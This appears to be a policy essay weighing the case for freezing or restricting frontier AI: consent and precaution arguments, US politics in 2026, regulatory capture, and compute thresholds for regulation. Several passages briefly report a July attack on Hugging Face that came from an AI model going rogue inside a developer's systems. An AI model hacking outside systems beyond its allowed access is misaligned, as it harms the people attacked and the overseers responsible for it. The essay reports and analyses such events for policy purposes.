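The demand for public buy-in rests on an argument about consent:

1. Developing superintelligence exposes everybody to a grave risk.
2. Nobody may expose other people to a grave risk without their consent.
3. The people exposed have not consented.
4. Therefore developers should stop until they have that consent.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the people they put at risk, although Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

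The second premise is too strong as it stands. Häggström takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead, including many that have made people richer and healthier. Without a veto, some people will bear a risk they refused, which Hansson would not call informed consent. Häggström therefore replaces individual consent with collective consent, which would need elections fought largely on AI risk and voters who understood it. Häggström's later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

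The collective version is more practical, but no institution can collect the world's consent, and American voters can't consent on behalf of Kenyans. The size of the risk also matters, because governments impose small risks on people all the time without a special vote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everyone name a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them.

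The consent argument can justify a freeze only on systems with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe, and only until a legitimate body has decided whether to allow them. For models whose dangers resemble those of other industries, the argument requires only that developers disclose the risks honestly and follow rules that an elected legislature has approved.

### Precaution

The first condition, a scientific consensus on safety, puts the burden of proof on those who want to build. This is a form of the *precautionary principle*, the general idea that governments should guard against possible harms before science has confirmed them. The principle began in environmental policy, and people use the name for very different rules.

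In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) separates weak forms of the principle from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak form, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein considers this sensible, almost a truism. Strong forms require regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is closer to the strong forms because it places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Sunstein also borrows a finer division from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, which the last column of the table applies to AI.

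| Version | What it requires | A possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not by itself rule out regulation | A regulator may demand tests before anyone has proved harm |
| Margin of safety | Limits sit below the level at which harm appears | Developers stop well short of the capability that worries experts |
| Best available technology | Anyone running an uncertain but serious risk uses the best protection, unless they show there is no appreciable risk | Developers of frontier models adopt the strongest known containment |
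| Prohibitory | Nobody runs such a risk without showing that it is not appreciable | Nobody trains a superintelligent system until it is shown to be safe |

The Statement belongs in the bottom row. Sunstein objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all", because there are risks on every side. For instance, releasing a model that finds software flaws might arm attackers, but withholding it might leave defenders exposed, so the principle forbids both. Sunstein argues that people find the principle usable only because they look at the new danger and overlook the dangers of preventing it.

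The best reply, which Sunstein has done much to develop, is to confine precaution to catastrophic or irreversible outcomes. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In AI, that might mean paying now for the ability to halt a training run, even if nobody ever uses it. For catastrophes, special precautions against the worst case can make sense. Limiting precaution in this way avoids the paralysis in many cases, since most losses from caution are neither catastrophic nor permanent.

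The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that *maximin*, the strategy of simply avoiding the worst case, is reasonable when the threat is credible, nobody can assign it a reliable probability, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they give up. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers these conditions with AI among the examples. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing between a 10% and a 60% chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years, and extinction is clearly unacceptable. The last condition is harder to meet, because eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and wealth. Sunstein also warns that earlier writers offered nuclear power and genetically modified crops as clear cases for maximin, and that those examples now look badly dated.

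Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the others, and how much people lose by avoiding it. This test favours narrow restrictions. A temporary freeze on the most capable general systems could pass if it left medical tools and existing models alone, but a halt to all AI research would probably fail. Where the possible harm is serious but recoverable, limited precaution supports testing and containment, which also allow time to learn more. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 law article, derives a duty to regulate AI from the precautionary principle and the human right to life, but regulation includes many measures short of a halt.

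### Future people and concentrated power

Extinction would also deprive later generations of existence. If present people owe them some protection, and there may be a great many of them, then even a small cut in the risk justifies a large sacrifice today. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The figure rises to 10 billion if it includes the 10<sup>16</sup> future people that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has given as a conservative estimate.

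Calculations like these can justify almost anything. Häggström cares about future generations, but he thinks the argument is an impractical detour when the people at risk include everyone now living. The argument does support slower work, perhaps much slower, because future people lose little if superintelligence arrives decades late but safely. It doesn't support a permanent ban, which would deny them the benefits of superintelligence.

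Another argument is that nobody should hold decisive power over others without being accountable to them. A few companies may soon control systems that could dominate economies and governments, and these companies answer mainly to their owners. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include trade unions and religious groups, objects to the concentration of power in "unaccountable institutions". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge led by popular video creators, complains of a "handful of companies" racing without oversight and asks for an international slowdown.

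But slowing everyone down leaves the same companies in front. A freeze could even strengthen them by stopping newcomers from catching up, and a freeze that exempted approved developers would create the monopoly that Ball fears. The premises about power better support oversight through outside inspection, competition law, and a public say in how companies use their most capable systems.

### The moral case against restriction

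People have a moral right to investigate the world and share what they find, whether or not a constitution protects research as speech. They shouldn't first have to convince an official that the results will be harmless. Anyone who wants to stop them must instead show a serious danger, which reverses the Wingspread rule. This also makes practical sense, because nobody can foresee what a line of research will reveal, and it may reveal how to make AI safer.

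Ball defends a version of freedom of inquiry that covers products as well as ideas. He argues that developers should be free to build and release new technology unless they act recklessly or with gross negligence, in which case courts can make them pay for the damage. Tegmark objects that if everyone were dead, there would be nobody to compensate. Ball concedes that lawsuits cannot deal with the most extreme risks and accepts that public policy has a role there. The case for freedom of inquiry is strongest for thinking, small experiments and publishing. It is weaker when an experiment puts outsiders at risk, as the July attack on Hugging Face did, and medical researchers already accept that they need permission to experiment on people. Freedom of inquiry is therefore a strong argument against banning a subject, but a much weaker one against setting safety conditions on a large training run.

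The argument from the duty to people who are dying now is harder to answer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent many of those deaths, those who want to delay it must justify the delay to the people it would have saved. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom a dangerous operation may be better than none, and builds models in which even high risks are often worth taking. The old, the sick and the poor have the most reason to want speed, because waiting would harm them most and they have less to lose. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore allow faster development.

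However, the daily death toll measures the harm of a day's delay only if superintelligence would work and soon end nearly all deaths. The signatories of the Statement also believe that specialized, controllable AI tools could deliver much of the medical progress. Häggström replies to Bostrom that a heart patient consents to the operation, whereas Bostrom's paper does not discuss asking for anyone's consent. But patients who might have lived without a delay have not consented to one either, so the objection also applies to delay.

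Bostrom's conclusions are also more limited than the surgical comparison suggests. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people now alive, and in a forum discussion of the paper Bostrom declined to defend that as the correct moral view. In many of the models, the best policy is to move fast until superintelligence is possible, then pause briefly before using it fully. The argument is a case against a long freeze on research, but it is compatible with holding a finished system back for months of testing.

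Another objection is that a restriction may be unfair. People everywhere share the risk of a catastrophe, but a restriction may let a few companies, officials and allied countries keep using the technology while everyone else waits for its benefits. Sunstein discusses a parallel case, genetically modified food, where strict rules against a speculative harm could deprive people in extreme poverty of cheap nutrition. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN in September 2026 to pace AI development, and those calls included capacity-building as well as restraint.

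This complaint is mostly about unequal restrictions. A freeze that also binds the leading laboratories is easier to defend to an excluded country than a licence that only those laboratories can obtain, though the freeze would still preserve their head start. If a government limits access, fairness requires it to give a reason for each exclusion beyond nationality or wealth, and to let hospitals and software defenders abroad apply for access.

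### A secret laboratory

Suppose a government bans companies from training models more capable than today's and moves that work into its own guarded laboratory. The staff have security clearances, the weights are stored on isolated machines, and no criminal or foreign spy obtains a copy. This could satisfy an official who worries about misuse and theft. But an accident would endanger the same people as before, and they would no longer know that the work was going on.

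The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent. Before it, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged this very unlikely, though in their report, dated 1946, they still described further work as "highly desirable". They were right about the atmosphere, but the test was carried out in secret and nobody outside the project had agreed to take the risk.

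The Statement contains no exemption for governments, so its signatories would have to oppose the laboratory. Bostrom, who is much more willing to take risks, also lists a national security exemption among the ways a pause could go wrong. Such an exemption could push AI towards destructive uses, reduce democratic oversight and make a coup easier. The safety work might also be less competent.

A legislature could partly remedy the breach by voting in public on whether the laboratory may exist, how much risk it may take and which outsiders inspect it, while keeping the designs secret, but voters in other countries would still have no say.

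## What pushes governments towards a freeze and what holds them back

Governments seldom settle arguments like these before they act. The officials who decide also have to think about their careers, rival agencies and their president or prime minister. These concerns can lead them to impose a restriction that the evidence doesn't support, or to reject one that it does.

### Why officials restrict on thin evidence

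In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began holding up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the evidence of its safety was thin. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, and President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. If she had held up a drug that would have saved thousands of lives, hardly anyone would have noticed, since patients who die for lack of a drug rarely know it could have saved them.

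Congress reacted in 1962 with a law that required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the law's cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He fitted a model to drug introductions before 1962 and used it to estimate that about 41 new drugs a year would have been introduced without the law. The actual average was about 16. Peltzman found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and he estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

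Critics disputed Peltzman's estimates of both the law's benefits and the innovation it prevented. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) objected that he judged a drug's worth by its sales, although doctors may go on prescribing a useless drug for years. Introductions of new drugs had also begun to fall before 1962, and they fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. The law probably did reduce innovation, but by less than Peltzman estimated.

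The usual explanation for such costs is that regulators get blamed for allowing something harmful but not for blocking something useful. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could not find one case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings on drugs it had approved were too many to count.

The blame officials expect can change how likely a disaster must be before they order a freeze. Suppose, for illustration, that a freeze would certainly do society 10 units of harm and would prevent a disaster that would do 100. The freeze is worth having if the chance of the disaster is above 10%. An official who expects all the blame for the disaster, but only a fifth of the blame for the harm done by the freeze, would order it at any chance above 2%. Another official might expect all the blame for the freeze,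 because the president notices every lost investment, but only half the blame for the disaster, because it would probably happen under a successor. That official would wait until the chance was above 20%.

The second official is plausible, because the comparison with drugs is limited. AI companies know roughly what a blocked release costs them, and their chief executives can call the president. Even with drugs, patients can make a delay visible. In the late 1980s people with AIDS, who knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for, protested at the FDA's headquarters, and the agency sped up access. The bias towards restriction should therefore be weakest when a government withdraws a model that people already use, and strongest when it stops early research, whose benefits nobody can yet name.

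Officials also know less than developers do. An official who can't tell which of five research projects is dangerous can only stop all five or none, and has to ask the companies for the information needed to be more selective. This makes broad restrictions more tempting and makes officials want early access to models.

Incidents add to the pressure. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy windows" for brief periods when a problem, a ready-made proposal and political interest coincide. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared in Congress two days after OpenAI disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face. People who believe the danger is real and expect the window to close have a reason to ask for more than the incident justifies.

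Finally, a new restriction gives some agency new authority. In May 2026 the Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves, according to a *Washington Post* story cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had started the discussion. Such rivalry can also slow a restriction down, since every agency has to agree to the text.

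### The order of May 21

On 21 May, President Trump was due to sign an order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. He called off the ceremony when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order, and that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against it. Sacks had earlier indicated that he would not object, but then told Trump, according to Politico, that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

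Trump said his reason was that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

Twelve days later, Trump signed a very similar order in private. The new text cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's verdict that this was the industry's "latest victory". But after BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the drafts, its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war". Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, notes that both versions expressly stated that they did not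 authorize compulsory licensing. The lobbying seems to have achieved little beyond a shorter review.

It also did not prevent harsher measures. Later in June the same administration took two Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request. Even before the May ceremony, Kahn writes, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Lobbyists had weeks to influence a general order while several agencies negotiated it, but very little time to influence an instruction to one company. A government that dislikes general rules may therefore impose more restrictions case by case, though a few months in one administration are limited evidence.

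### From "looking at controls" to the Super Intelligence Force

Trump felt both pressures after the July attack. "We're looking at controls," he told a reporter on 29 July (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). But he did not want to restrict companies so much that "we come in second to China", which he said had "virtually no controls". He was wrong about products, since China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. However, those rules mostly cover content and do little to limit frontier research.

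Financial interests, like rivalry, discourage governments from imposing a freeze. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was in the Oval Office when Trump made these remarks. Semafor reported in May that companies were already struggling with shortages and slow energy projects, and feared that regulation would slow them further. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions reports that senior officials had discussed taking shares in the major AI companies. A government that owned part of OpenAI could lose money by restricting its models.

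People who accept that AI is dangerous may still doubt that the state can regulate it well. The May draft gave the Treasury a leading role, and an industry source asked Axios what expertise it had in software flaws. The deadline for the June order's review framework passed on 1 August with no public announcement, according to TechCentral.ie. A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" was having a chilling effect on American companies. These are good reasons to doubt a system in which officials judge each model on its merits, though weaker reasons to reject a freeze, which is crude but needs less expertise to run.

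In late September several AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House, after some of them called for a slower pace. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice president, Bessent and Sacks are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

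Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that the Force would assess the risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). This states a purpose but sets no legal limit, and the members can decide what counts as "overregulation", though they may not agree on much. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Bessent and Wiles among those who have quietly encouraged some oversight, and Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among those wary of it. Scott Kupor, another of the leaders, told Curi that the worst mistake would be to write rules that assume knowledge will stand still.

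The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. But the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, though they have so far not said what the penalty would be. They also assigned Michael to build a reporting system.

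### Voters

The politics changed again in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January, a few weeks before the Force's deadline. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups favouring AI safety did well. Transformer considers strong legislation much more likely than before, although Trump could still veto it. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the AI issues candidates campaigned on were job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A freeze on frontier research would do little about any of these soon, so the election gave Congress more of a mandate to act on AI in general than to impose a freeze.

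Polls find wide support for restriction, but the questions are often worded in ways that make it easy to say yes. Kahn reports that in a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which is not a neutral party, 79% favoured government safety tests before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that pose a national security threat. Kahn gives no sample size. The second question assumes that the model is a threat, which is usually the point in dispute. Neither question, as Kahn reports it, mentions any downside of the policy.

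In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to weigh AI rules against the speed of development. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is better evidence that people will accept some delay, but keeping rules is a much milder policy than stopping research. The Institute's 2025 poll of 2,000 adults on superintelligence addressed a freeze more directly, but its 64% included both people who never wanted superintelligence built and people who wanted proof of safety first.

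Two older polls suggest how much wording can affect support for a pause. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the framing. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a separate sample in its own words and estimated support at 51%, with 25% opposed. Differences between the samples may explain part of that gap. More people supported a pause than opposed it in every version.

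Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) reports that 272 experts surveyed by MIT gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as either $100 billion in losses or a million deaths. A bad enough cyberattack could cause those losses without killing anywhere near a million people, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

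### What Beijing says about losing control

Chinese official language on the danger of AI has become much stronger, though American opponents of a freeze usually assume that China would carry on. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the challenges of governing AI. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers interpret the phrase rendered here as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

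The essay does not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view without signalling a change of policy. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a similar concern in a Chinese safety framework, which warns of AI's "self-accelerating trend". But Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The same government can hold both views, just as Trump can consider controls while promising not to restrict anyone.

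Three days after the essay appeared, Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. The reported agreements weaken the claim that Chinese leaders don't care about loss of control, but they are not evidence that China would stop if the United States did.

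### Do leading companies want restriction?

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May order, so a sceptic may wonder whether they wanted safety or an advantage over their rivals. The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason for suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now known as *regulatory capture*. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they lobby hard for it, while millions of customers each lose too little to notice. Stigler listed barriers to new competitors and limits on substitute products among the favours that industries seek. In AI, an expensive licence could be such a barrier, and the substitutes are cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

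Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how two groups can support the same law for different reasons. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked the bans because they removed legal competition for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, so the bootleggers didn't need to say anything in public. Such alliances can distort the details of a rule. Ackerman and Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes how environmentalists and producers of dirty eastern coal both backed a requirement for pollution-control equipment on new power stations. The requirement applied even to stations burning cleaner western coal, which therefore lost much of its advantage.

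Parts of the AI record fit this theory. People who spoke to Semafor said that in May OpenAI was seeking state-level regulation with the White House's approval. Under the June order, a developer and the government jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get a new model early, and early access could be a valuable favour. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Stigler would have expected such a body to write standards that its founders already meet.

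Other evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Meta and xAI are also large and rich enough to afford compliance, yet they opposed the order. Restrictions have so far fallen mainly on the leaders, because rules about frontier models apply to whoever is at the frontier. Anthropic suffered most: the White House limited access to Mythos while paying less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. In July OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others in an open letter supporting open-source AI, including the continued availability of Chinese models. A company trying to suppress substitutes would not sign such a letter unless it was mainly for show. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) suspects that it might be.

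One test of whether a company's support is sincere or self-serving is whether its position changes with its interests. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter when xAI was new and had no model that the pause would have stopped. By May 2026 xAI was building advanced models, and Musk lobbied against even a voluntary review. Either self-interest or a growing fear of China would explain the change.

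Sam Altman's record is harder to explain with the capture theory, which holds that leading companies want licensing to keep out newcomers. In May 2023 the head of OpenAI told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was a leader both times, so under the theory he should have kept asking for licensing. His answers follow the political mood in Washington more closely than OpenAI's position in the market.

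A better test is whether a company still supports restriction after being harmed by it. In early June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Its chief executive then signed a July petition for tools to "buy time", after the government had taken two of the company's models offline. That is some evidence of sincerity, but signing a petition takes little effort and a general slowdown might protect Anthropic's lead. It would be more convincing if a leading company accepted a limit on using new models internally to build their successors, asked for lighter duties on smaller rivals, or still supported restriction after falling behind. The amendments it privately proposes to draft laws would be even better evidence, because a self-serving company has reason to praise a bill in public while asking for exemptions in private. A legislature could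 require companies to publish these amendments.

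## Choosing what to restrict and where to set the threshold

Officials who decide to restrict frontier AI have to choose what to restrict and how big or capable a model or company must be for the restriction to apply. A poor choice can stop a lot of harmless work and still miss the model that caused concern.

### Seven possible targets

The table follows a model from the hardware that trains it to the people who use it.

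| Target | Who has to comply | How a breach would come to light | Harmless work it would also affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chip makers, cloud companies, owners of data centres | Sales records, electricity use, satellite images | Weather forecasting, drug research, ordinary AI services |
| Training runs | Developers | Computing logs, cloud bills, whistleblowers | Large specialized models, safety research on new models |
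| Named lines of research | Scientists and their employers | Rarely, unless someone publishes or talks | Defensive work on the same problem |
| Internal use of models to build successors | A few leading developers | Logs of what AI agents did, inspectors inside the company | Bug fixes, testing, safety research |
| Weights | Developers and anyone with a copy | At once if someone publishes them, perhaps never if someone steals them | Outside research, private use on a hospital's own machines |
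| Publication | Researchers, journals, conferences | At once | Teaching, peer review, repair of the flaws described |
| Public access | Companies that host models | At once, since anyone can try to log in | Nearly everything customers do |

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are training a frontier model, answering customers or simulating the weather. A limit on chips also slows a whole industry or country, so it is a poor response to worries about one model.

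A limit on training runs is more selective and takes effect before a dangerous model exists, but the developer may hold the only records. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, put duties only on developers. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. Those companies' invoices would have given a regulator a second set of figures to compare with the developer's.

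Lines of research are even harder to police, and also hard to define. Cryptographers gain confidence in a cipher by trying to break it, so a ban on breaking encryption would also stop them from testing replacement ciphers. A ban on a single method would restrict less research, but naming the method would show rivals what to investigate.

A rule about internal use reaches the strongest models, which are often unreleased. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In November 2026, the company's best unreleased model scored 186.3 and its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The July attack on Hugging Face came from inside a developer's own systems, and SB 53 did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t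 cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

A breach of the restriction would be hard to detect because it would take place on private servers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. Without a similar arrangement, a regulator would depend on whistleblowers.

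Rules about weights, publication and public access are easier to enforce, but they apply only after the research has been done. Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule about weights has to work the first time. A restriction on access takes effect quickly, as it did in June, but doesn't stop the developer from training the next model.

### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold to decide which models a rule covers. A rule of thumb for estimating training compute appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper led by Jared Kaplan, who is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers, or weights) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So:

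training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the training would take about 69 days.

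The rule needs adjusting for many newer models. Some use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the rule should count only that fraction. It also omits most of the computing in *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model writes many trial answers and learns from those that score well.

The three best-known laws set their thresholds as follows:

- The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its total training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The underlying test is whether the model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the line or change the figure.
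- California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes by the developer. Its heaviest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version also required a compute cost above $100 million, but amendments brought the law into line with California's figures for compute and revenue.

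Llama 3.1 is above the European threshold but well below the American ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Why compute thresholds age

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, an equally capable one would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, two years later. The later model would be just as dangerous but would fall below even the European threshold.

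The calculated sixfold improvement may be too high for developers working far below the frontier. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup>.

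Thresholds were also based on the expectation that the best models would keep getting bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each of OpenAI's earlier GPT models was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to continue that trend, but OpenAI did not follow it.

The clearest sign that the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation threshold is becoming outdated came on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer operations than that, many of them considerably fewer. They included some models that advanced the frontier. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Kaplan also thinks that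 a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one run.

A commenter replying to backslashN points out that Anthropic's strongest models, the Mythos and Fable series, may well be exceptions that used more compute. If so, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic as a developer, but the duties specific to each frontier model would not apply to much of what it releases. Another developer could build models with similar abilities and not be covered by the law at all.

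The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are an easy first filter to apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what a developer must do. Developers can calculate training compute before a run begins, without testing anything, and a threshold exempts almost everyone who poses no serious risk. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the filter but doesn't refute this argument, because the threshold can be changed.

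However, a threshold lowered to keep up with two years of progress, to 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would start to cover start-ups and well-funded university projects. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and works at the speed in the Llama example, that many operations cost less than $4 million, compared with $14 million for 10<sup>25</sup> and about $140 million for 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, and a California bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would adopt one. At a sixfold improvement a year, that tenfold reduction would offset about 15 months of progress.

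A revenue test protects small developers, but it also exempts those whose models are dangerous. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) warns in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Somebody must therefore have the power to change the threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have given that power to a state agency from 2027, with a separate cost test of $10 million for models made by fine-tuning. Federal legislators now have to be more explicit, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to set a figure, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) goes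 too far in concluding that legislators can no longer leave definitions to agencies. A bill that relies on compute should include that authorization and a deadline for each review.

### A limit based on prediction

Another option is to measure the partly trained model. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, and developers can measure it before the riskier second stage, reinforcement learning, begins.

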